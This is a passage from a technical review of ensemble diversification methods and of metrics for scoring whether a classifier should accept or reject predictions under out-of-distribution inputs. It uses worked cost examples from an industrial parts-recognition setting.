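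*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, which attaches several output layers, or heads, to one shared network. It trains the heads to be statistically independent on the unlabeled images, not simply to disagree. With two classes, a head that always gives the opposite answer to another disagrees with it completely but relies on the same features. OODD would wrongly count this as perfect diversity. A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads differ most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. On photographs of birds whose background usually matched their species, DivDis raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by more than 15%.

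*Scalable Ensemble Diversification*, the method whose detection results appeared in the previous section, needs no OOD images. Rubinstein and colleagues have the members disagree on difficult training images instead. For each batch of images, the program does the following:

1. It computes each member's ordinary loss on the true labels.
2. It computes the ensemble's loss on each image, and gives the image a weight equal to that loss divided by the square of the batch's average loss.
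3. It picks two members at random and computes the D-BAT penalty for their agreement on each image, multiplied by the image's weight.
4. It adds the weighted penalties, multiplied by a chosen strength λ, to the ordinary loss, and updates the last two layers of the networks.

If four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, the average is 0.5 and the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 6.8, so the penalty falls mostly on the difficult image. If all the losses were ten times as large, as they might be early in training, the weights would be a tenth as large. The members therefore learn the task before the pressure to disagree grows. Using one random pair also saves computation, since an ensemble of 50 members has 1,225 pairs.

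The method improved accuracy under covariate shift. On ImageNet-R, a single network reached 44.7% accuracy, while ensembles trained this way reached 48.7% with five members and 53.8% with 50.

The loss of accuracy on familiar images depends on λ and can be extreme. The version that best detected corrupted ImageNet photographs had an ID accuracy of 1.0%. Its five members gave five different labels to practically every image, familiar or corrupted. It could still detect the corrupted images because the probabilities its members assigned differed slightly more on them.

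This useless classifier would get a respectable DQ score. If its label matches only one of its five members' labels, IDD and OODD are both 0.8, and DQ₁ is 0.32. The ordinary deep ensemble was 85.5% accurate, but its members gave an average of only 1.09 different labels per image on mildly corrupted photographs. If each extra label came from one member, the deep ensemble's OODD was about 0.02 and its DQ₁ about 0.04.

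### When forced diversity does harm

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles with rewards or penalties for diversity on the ordinary training images. Rewarding diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. The accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet fell from 71.5% to 70.2% at the strongest setting. Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 followed the same pattern, so lower accuracy on familiar images didn't come with higher accuracy on this shifted test set.

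Abe and colleagues explain that large networks are usually confident and right. When all ensemble members give the true class a probability near 1, they can become more diverse only if at least one of them moves away from the right answer. The members became more diverse mostly on images that an ordinary ensemble would have labeled correctly. Small networks make more errors and uncertain predictions, which diversity can improve.

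The networks in the industrial parts study are based on LeNet, which counts as small in this research. Even so, forced diversity might well harm them too, because they were already about 98% accurate on the five known parts.

The gains that Rubinstein and colleagues report don't contradict this, because their method concentrates the penalty on images that the ensemble gets wrong. The D-BAT result on tissue images from Camelyon17 also makes sense. Networks with equal ID accuracy can differ widely in OOD accuracy there, so training a second network to find another rule can help more.

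More recent work limits the harm by rewarding disagreement on altered images. *Breaking Diversity Collapse* (2026) keeps a trained network fixed, attaches five small heads, and randomly blurs about 30% of the images during training. The heads learn the true labels of the sharp images and are rewarded for disagreeing on the blurred ones. With three such networks, ID accuracy was 98.3%, against 98.4% without the reward. AUROC based on disagreement rose by 2.1 to 2.7 points on four other collections with one network design, and by 0.4 to 1.3 points with another.

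The second design improved AUROC but raised the false positive rate at 95% recall on the near set from 36.0% to 39.5%. And because a blurred image still shows a known class, the method trains the heads to disagree on inputs they might have labeled correctly. This could cause unnecessary alarms in a factory with a dirty lens.

### Separate data for tuning and testing

Testing on the same kind of OOD data that guided the training overstates how well an ensemble handles unfamiliar data. On Camelyon17, an ordinary ensemble of two networks was 80.9% accurate. D-BAT raised this to 91.9% when the unlabeled images came from the test hospital, but only to 85.9% when they came from a different one. More than half of the gain therefore depended on training with images from the test hospital.

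The best choice of images also differs between methods. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested D-BAT and DivDis on images where they controlled how often the misleading rule was right. (This is Harold Benoit, not the co-author of the DQ score.) D-BAT worked best when the rule was always wrong on the unlabeled images, and DivDis when it was right half the time. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and training more than two members didn't help.

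A method that trains without OOD images can still use them indirectly, through model selection. Rubinstein and colleagues report the ensembles that did best on the OOD sets in their tables, so some of the ensembles' modest lead over a single network may come from this selection.

A tester who wants to tune an ensemble for OODD or the DQ score should therefore use one kind of OOD data for tuning and another for the final test. A random split of Thuy and Benoit's 3,000 OOD images would put pictures of the same fork in both sets. Splitting by part is better, but similar parts should stay together. The three forks could go into the tuning set, for example, and the two gears and the pinion, which is itself a small gear, into the test set. The tester should fix β and all other settings before looking at the test set. (A rejection threshold may still not carry over from one set to the other.)

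The tester should also set a minimum ID accuracy for the ensemble and for each member, and measure both with true labels. The member scores from Thuy and Benoit's software can't replace this check. In the example with eight members, each good member has a DQ₁ of 0.33 and each weak member has 0.70, so the two weak members would appear to be the best.

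## Scoring the decision to accept or reject a prediction

A factory uses an ensemble's uncertainty to decide whether to accept a label or send the image to a person. The DQ score doesn't account for this decision or its consequences. Other scores account for both, and they can also compare an ensemble with a single network.

### What each outcome costs

After finding that AUROC and OSCR could rank the same methods in opposite orders, Franc and colleagues defined the best system as the one with the lowest average cost. A system can mislabel an ID input that it accepts, reject an ID input, or accept an OOD input. If the first of these costs 1, the second c_R and the third c_O, the average cost per input is

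cost = (1 − π) · [a · e + (1 − a) · c_R] + π · o · c_O

Here π is the share of inputs that are OOD, a is the share of ID inputs the system accepts, e is the error rate among accepted ID inputs, and o is the share of OOD inputs the system accepts.

Suppose a check by a person costs a fifth as much as a wrong label (c_R = 0.2), and a label on a new part is as costly as any other wrong label (c_O = 1). Two systems, P and Q, then have these costs:

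| System | ID inputs accepted | Errors among them | OOD inputs accepted | Cost with 10% OOD | Cost with 1% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 1% | 40% | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| Q | 98% | 1% | 60% | 0.072 | 0.020 |

With 10% OOD inputs, for example, the cost of P is 0.9 · (0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.2) + 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.066. This is lower than the cost of Q because P lets fewer new parts through. When only 1% of the parts are new, Q has the lower cost, because most of the parts that P sends to a person are familiar. The two systems have equal costs at an OOD share of 7.1%, so a manager who is confident that the share is well below 7% can choose Q without knowing the exact share.

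Franc and colleagues also allow for a cost of correctly rejecting an OOD input, which this example sets to zero. In a real factory, someone has to check the new part too. If that check also has a cost of 0.2, the tie moves to 8.7%.

No fixed β can reproduce this change of winner, because the DQ formula does not include the OOD share. Thuy and Benoit advise choosing β by weighing costs, but their advice does not mention the OOD share either. Suppose a tester put ID acceptance and OOD rejection into the DQ formula in place of agreement and disagreement. The terms would be 0.90 and 0.60 for P, and 0.98 and 0.40 for Q, and P would win in both factories at every β above 0.33. The tester could choose a lower β for the second factory, but would need the cost calculation to know that this was necessary.

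### When the costs or the OOD share are unknown

Costs can be hard to set because they often come in different units, such as minutes of an expert's time and damaged products. Franc and colleagues suggest setting limits instead. The user sets a minimum share of ID inputs to accept and a maximum share of OOD inputs to accept, then picks the system that meets both limits with the lowest error rate on accepted ID inputs. This method doesn't require knowing what share of all inputs is OOD.

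A user who knows what share of all inputs are OOD can instead limit the share of accepted inputs that are OOD. For P, the share of accepted inputs that are OOD is 4.7% when 10% of all inputs are OOD and 0.4% when 1% are.

*SCOD*, the follow-up paper by Franc and colleagues, defines a risk that also doesn't depend on the OOD share: (1 − α) · e + α · o, with a minimum for a. P and Q have the same error rate on accepted ID inputs, but P accepts fewer OOD inputs, so P has the lower risk at every α above zero. Q can win only if P falls short of the minimum. For instance, if the user requires the system to accept 95% of ID inputs, P qualifies only with a looser threshold. The minimum is the only part of the score that penalizes unnecessary rejections, so choosing it matters as much as choosing α.

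### Why the best rule needs two kinds of evidence

The cost model also determines which inputs a system should accept. For an input x, let p_I(x) and p_O(x) be its probability densities under the ID and OOD distributions, and let r(x) be the expected ID error, the probability that the label is wrong if x is ID. Apart from a common factor, the expected costs of the two decisions are

- accepting: (1 − π) · p_I(x) · r(x) + π · p_O(x) · c_O
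- rejecting: (1 − π) · p_I(x) · c_R

The system should accept when accepting costs less. Dividing both lines by (1 − π) · p_I(x) gives the rule that Franc and colleagues prove optimal, which is to accept if

r(x) + c_O · π/(1 − π) · g(x) < c_R

where g(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x) is the OOD-to-ID likelihood ratio. With the costs used above, the left side has to be below 0.2. Three images illustrate why the rule needs both terms:

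| Image | r | g | Left side, 10% OOD | Left side, 1% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a hammer | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hammer seen end-on, easily mistaken for a hook | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| New part that resembles a hammer | 0.01 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.06 |

The first and third images have the same expected ID error, so softmax confidence can't separate them even if it is perfectly calibrated. The first and second have the same likelihood ratio, so a perfect OOD detector would accept both. The right decision for the third image also depends on the OOD share. The system should reject it in the first factory but accept it in the second, where new parts are so rare that the image is more likely to show a hammer.

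Rules that use limits instead of costs have the same form, but with a different multiple of g. In the artificial example with methods A, B and C, Franc and colleagues added a method D in which this multiple could vary freely. Under the limits in that example, D's error rate on accepted ID inputs was 13.3%, lower than A's or B's.

On real images, Franc and colleagues combined softmax confidence with one of two OOD detectors, KNN or ViM. With handwritten digits as ID and letters as OOD, ViM and confidence together had an AUROC of 0.987 and an OSCR of 0.996, at least as good as the best single detector on both metrics. Their results include exceptions to their claim that the pairs did better in all metrics. With pictures of clothing as OOD, a detector called ReAct had an AUROC of 0.985 alone, and the better pair had 0.976. The comparison also favors the pairs, because each point on a pair's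 curve can use a different multiple of g, chosen on the evaluation data.

### Learning the likelihood ratio

An ensemble estimates r(x) as one minus the confidence of its averaged prediction. The ratio g(x) is harder to estimate because the training data contain no OOD inputs. Franc and colleagues prove in *SCOD* that no algorithm can learn a near-optimal rule from ID data alone for every possible OOD distribution, however much ID data it has. For example, two factories can train on identical pictures of known parts and later receive different new parts, and there is no way to tell from the pictures which new parts each factory will receive.

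Their method, POSCOD, therefore also uses unlabeled images recorded while the system is running, some of which show new parts:

1. Train the classifier on the labeled images and use one minus its confidence as r.
2. Train a second classifier to tell the labeled images from the recorded ones.
3. Estimate the share of OOD images among the recorded ones, and use it to convert the second classifier's output into g.
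4. Add r and a multiple of g, and set the threshold so that the system accepts the required share of ID images.

Suppose 10% of the recorded images are OOD and the two sets are the same size. If the second classifier assigns an image twice as high a probability of being a recorded image as of being a labeled one, then 0.1 · g + 0.9 = 2, so g is 11.

With ImageNet as the ID data, Franc and colleagues measured the area under the curve of SCOD risk against the required share of accepted ID images. Lower values are better:

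| Evidence used | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 17.5% | 13.6% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Learned ratio | 14.3% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| Both, added | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

The sum cut the risk by more than half in most cases, although neither term was good alone. However, half of the recorded images were OOD, and they came from the same collections as the test images. The reduction would probably be smaller for a factory whose next new part differs from those it has already recorded.

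The rule also needs a good estimate of the likelihood ratio. When Franc and colleagues instead added the score of an existing detector, ReAct, to softmax confidence, the risk fell to 6.8% on iNaturalist but rose slightly on SSB-hard, to 17.9%. An ensemble's disagreement could replace the detector's score, but neither is a likelihood ratio.

### Two thresholds and the best F1

Li and colleagues also use two kinds of evidence, but they give each its own threshold instead of adding them. (DS in the names of their metrics stands for "double scoring".) They compute DS-F1 on a test set that contains both ID and OOD images:

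1. Give every image an OOD score, which is higher for images that seem familiar, and a confidence score, which is higher for labels that seem right.
2. Choose a threshold for each score, and accept an image only if it reaches both.
3. Count the correct acceptances, which are the accepted ID images with the right label.
4. Divide this number by all accepted images to get precision, and by all ID images to get recall.
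5. Compute F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a grid of threshold pairs, and keep the highest F1.

The F1 in step 5 simplifies to

F1 = 2 · correct acceptances / (all acceptances + all ID images)

Suppose a test set has 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images. A rule correctly accepts 750 of the ID images, wrongly accepts 50 more and accepts 200 of the OOD images. Precision is 750 out of 1,000 accepted images and recall is 750 out of 1,000 ID images, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75.

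Unlike the DQ score, DS-F1 rewards accuracy directly. Recall is calculated over all ID images, so rejecting an error doesn't raise it. A classifier with 77% accuracy can't score above 2 · 0.77/1.77, or 0.87, even if it rejects every error and every OOD image.

### The lowest risk at each coverage

DS-F1 describes a single pair of thresholds. DS-AURC covers the whole range from strict to lenient. For every pair of thresholds, the program computes two quantities:

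- coverage, the share of ID images that the system accepts
- selective risk, the number of accepted ID errors plus accepted OOD images, divided by all accepted images

The rule in the example has a coverage of 0.8 and a selective risk of 250/1,000, or 0.25. Franc and colleagues would give the same rule a selective risk of 50/800, or 0.0625, which is not comparable with 0.25 because they count only ID images and track accepted OOD images separately.

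Many threshold pairs can have the same coverage. A strict OOD threshold with a lenient confidence threshold may accept as many ID images as the reverse, but with a different risk. The program divides coverage into narrow bands, keeps the lowest risk in each band, and computes the area under the resulting curve, where a smaller area is better.

### Results on OpenOOD

Li and colleagues tested the metrics on OpenOOD, a standard collection of OOD benchmarks. The table shows some results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Rows with one score give the ordinary F1 and AURC on the mixed test set, and rows with two scores give DS-F1 and DS-AURC. Gram is another OOD detector.

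| Scores used | F1, near (%) | F1, far (%) | AURC, near | AURC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 67.4 | 57.0 | 0.203 | 0.368 |
| ViM | 59.9 | 55.1 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| ViM and confidence | 67.5 | 58.9 | 0.198 | 0.321 |
| Gram | 53.2 | 46.1 | 0.536 | 0.549 |
| Gram and confidence | 67.4 | 59.2 | 0.201 | 0.313 |

Gram was a poor score alone, but combined with confidence it gave the best results of any pair in the study on far OOD images. On near images, no second score raised F1 by more than 0.3 points. Similarly, on ImageNet, the best second score lowered AURC from 0.098 to 0.077 on far images and from 0.241 to 0.226 on near ones, and F1 rose by at most 0.6 points on either.

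A pair of scores can't do worse than either score alone, because a very low threshold disables the other. Li and colleagues prove this and present it as a guarantee, but it also makes a higher DS-F1 on the same images weak evidence that the second score is useful.

On near images, better training helped more than a second score did. SURE+, a training method from the same paper, combines stronger image augmentation, weight averaging and other changes. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7%. With confidence as the only score, it raised F1 from 67.4% to 70.7% on near images and from 57.0% to 61.4% on far ones.

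The metrics were also meant to settle conflicts like the one between standard training and CutMix. With the KLM detector, standard training had a higher DS-F1 on both near images (67.4% vs. 66.0%) and far images (57.1% vs. 55.9%), and Li and colleagues conclude that it is better overall. But with the KNN detector, CutMix scored higher on far images (59.8% vs. 58.3%) and lower on near ones (66.6% vs. 67.7%). Each DS-F1 score therefore applies to a combination of network, detector and OOD set, and changing any of them can change the ranking.

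### Thresholds chosen on the test set

DS-F1 uses the thresholds that work best on the test images, which nobody can know in advance. Li and colleagues measured the effect by choosing thresholds on validation data, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, and then applying them to a test set with handwritten digits (MNIST) as the OOD set. These are the F1 values on the test set, in percent:

| Scores used | Thresholds from validation | Best thresholds on the test set |
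|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Choosing the thresholds on the test set raised the result for the pair from 26.0 to 31.9. This 5.9-point gain is larger than the difference between any two rows in either column. Part of the gain comes from the change of OOD set, since thresholds that suit photographs of animals and vehicles may not suit digits. The validation thresholds were far too strict for the digits. The validation confidence threshold was 0.927, while the best one on the test set was 0.371.

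With the validation thresholds, the pair still beat ReAct alone by 1.1 points. This is better evidence for double scoring than the main results, because the metric's construction no longer guarantees the pair's lead, but it comes from one network and one pair of OOD sets. DS-AURC has the same weakness as the main results at every level of coverage, since it always keeps the lowest risk on the test set.

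Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticize the related habit of setting a separate threshold for each OOD set. They tested a detector called ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10. When they set the threshold for each OOD set so that the false alarm and miss rates were equal, both rates were 4.7% on TinyImageNet and 18.5% on house numbers. But a deployed system has only one threshold. With a single threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ID images, ODIN missed 4.3% of the TinyImageNet images and 50.9% of the house numbers. They recommend choosing one threshold on ID data or a separate OOD set and using it for all test sets.

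### The mix of ID and OOD images

F1 also depends on how many OOD images the tester collected. If the test set in the earlier example had 5,000 OOD images instead of 1,000, the same rule would accept 1,000 of them instead of 200. Its F1 would fall from 0.75 to 1,500/2,800, or 0.54, even though it would treat each kind of image as before. Its selective risk would rise from 0.25 to 0.58. DS-F1 would choose new thresholds for the larger set, which could make the drop in F1 smaller.

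This probably explains the low values in the threshold experiment. The search includes a rule that accepts everything, which would have an F1 of about 0.52 with 77% accuracy and equal numbers of ID and OOD images. The best F1 on the test set was 0.319, so the set must have had almost three OOD images for every ID image, or more.

A tester can correct for the mix by measuring the acceptance rates separately and combining them with the OOD share expected in use:

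F1 = 2t / (1 + a + o · π/(1 − π))

Here t is the share of ID images that the system accepts and labels correctly, and a, o and π are as before. The rule in the example would have an F1 of 0.83 in a factory where 1% of the parts are new.

Even with the right mix, F1 doesn't reflect the user's costs. By this formula, Q has a higher F1 than P until the OOD share reaches 35%, but in the earlier example P costs less from 7.1%. If 20% of the parts were new, a factory choosing by F1 would pick the more expensive system.

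The DQ score doesn't depend on the mix, which makes it easier to compare scores from test sets with different proportions. But the proportions in the factory determined whether P or Q was cheaper, and the DQ score doesn't take them into account.

### AUGRC and AUTC

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticize AURC for giving too much weight to very confident errors. Suppose two classifiers each make 2 errors in 100 predictions. Ranked from most to least confident, the first classifier's errors are in places 1 and 100, and the second's are in places 50 and 51. In both rankings, a random correct prediction is equally likely to be above or below a random error, so both classifiers have an AUROC of 0.5. But AURC is 0.052 for the first classifier and 0.014 for the second. The first classifier's most confident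 prediction is an error, so its selective risk is 1 when only that prediction is accepted and stays high when only a few more are.

Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones, and then averages over all levels of coverage. Both classifiers get 0.010. In general,

AUGRC = (1 − R) · A · (1 − A) + ½ · (1 − A)²

where A is accuracy and R is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random error. Lower is better, and an improvement in either A or R always lowers the score. AUGRC is half the probability that, of two random predictions, both are wrong or the more confident one is the only wrong one. (Traub and colleagues call it the whole probability, but their formula gives half.)

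Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence measures on six data sets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, AURC gave a better score to a method that was worse in both accuracy and confidence ranking, because the other method had made a few very confident errors. Those errors were on ambiguous or mislabeled images, so AURC may also magnify the effect of mistakes in the test labels.

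A tester can include OOD images in AUGRC by counting each one as an error, but the score then also depends on the ratio of OOD to ID images. With twice as many OOD as ID images, as in the industrial parts study, A can't exceed one third, and even a perfect ranking would have an AUGRC of at least 0.22.

AUTC, which averages false alarms and missed OOD images over all thresholds from 0 to 1, measures how far apart the ID and OOD uncertainty values are. AUTC and AUROC can rank two detectors in opposite orders. On TinyImageNet, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that ODIN had a better AUROC than SNGP (99.1% versus 97.4%) but a worse AUTC (33.6% versus 26.4%, where lower is better). ODIN's uncertainty values for ID images were less concentrated near zero.

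AUTC doesn't depend on the mix of ID and OOD images, but it depends on the scale of the uncertainty values. If every ID image has a value of 0.04 and every OOD image 0.25, AUTC is 0.395. Taking the square root of all values lowers it to 0.35, although the order of the images is the same and a threshold can still separate them perfectly. AUTC also gives false alarms and missed OOD images equal weight. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, points out that AUTC ignores whether the model labels ID inputs correctly.

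### Choosing a score

The right score depends on the decision that the tester has to make:

| Decision | Score | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Which system to install where costs and the OOD share are roughly known | Average cost | The costs, the OOD share, and the share at which the winner changes |
| Which system to install under fixed limits | Error rate on accepted ID inputs | The limits, and which systems can't meet them |
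| Whether to add an OOD detector to a confidence score | DS-F1, with thresholds from validation data | Results for each score alone, and the numbers of ID and OOD images |
| Which confidence measure ranks errors best, before choosing a threshold | AUGRC | Accuracy, and the AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions |
| How much room for error there is in setting the threshold | AUTC | False alarms and missed OOD images at one fixed threshold |

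For a system that will go into use, average cost is usually the best choice, even if the costs are rough guesses. A manager can vary the guesses to see whether the winner changes. The other scores also assume costs, but the assumptions are harder to see. F1, for example, implied that P was worth choosing only if more than a third of the parts were new.

Whichever score testers use, they should report the share of ID inputs accepted, the error rate on those accepted inputs, and the share of OOD inputs accepted, all at a threshold chosen without the test data. Readers can then put these three numbers into the cost formula with their own costs and OOD share.
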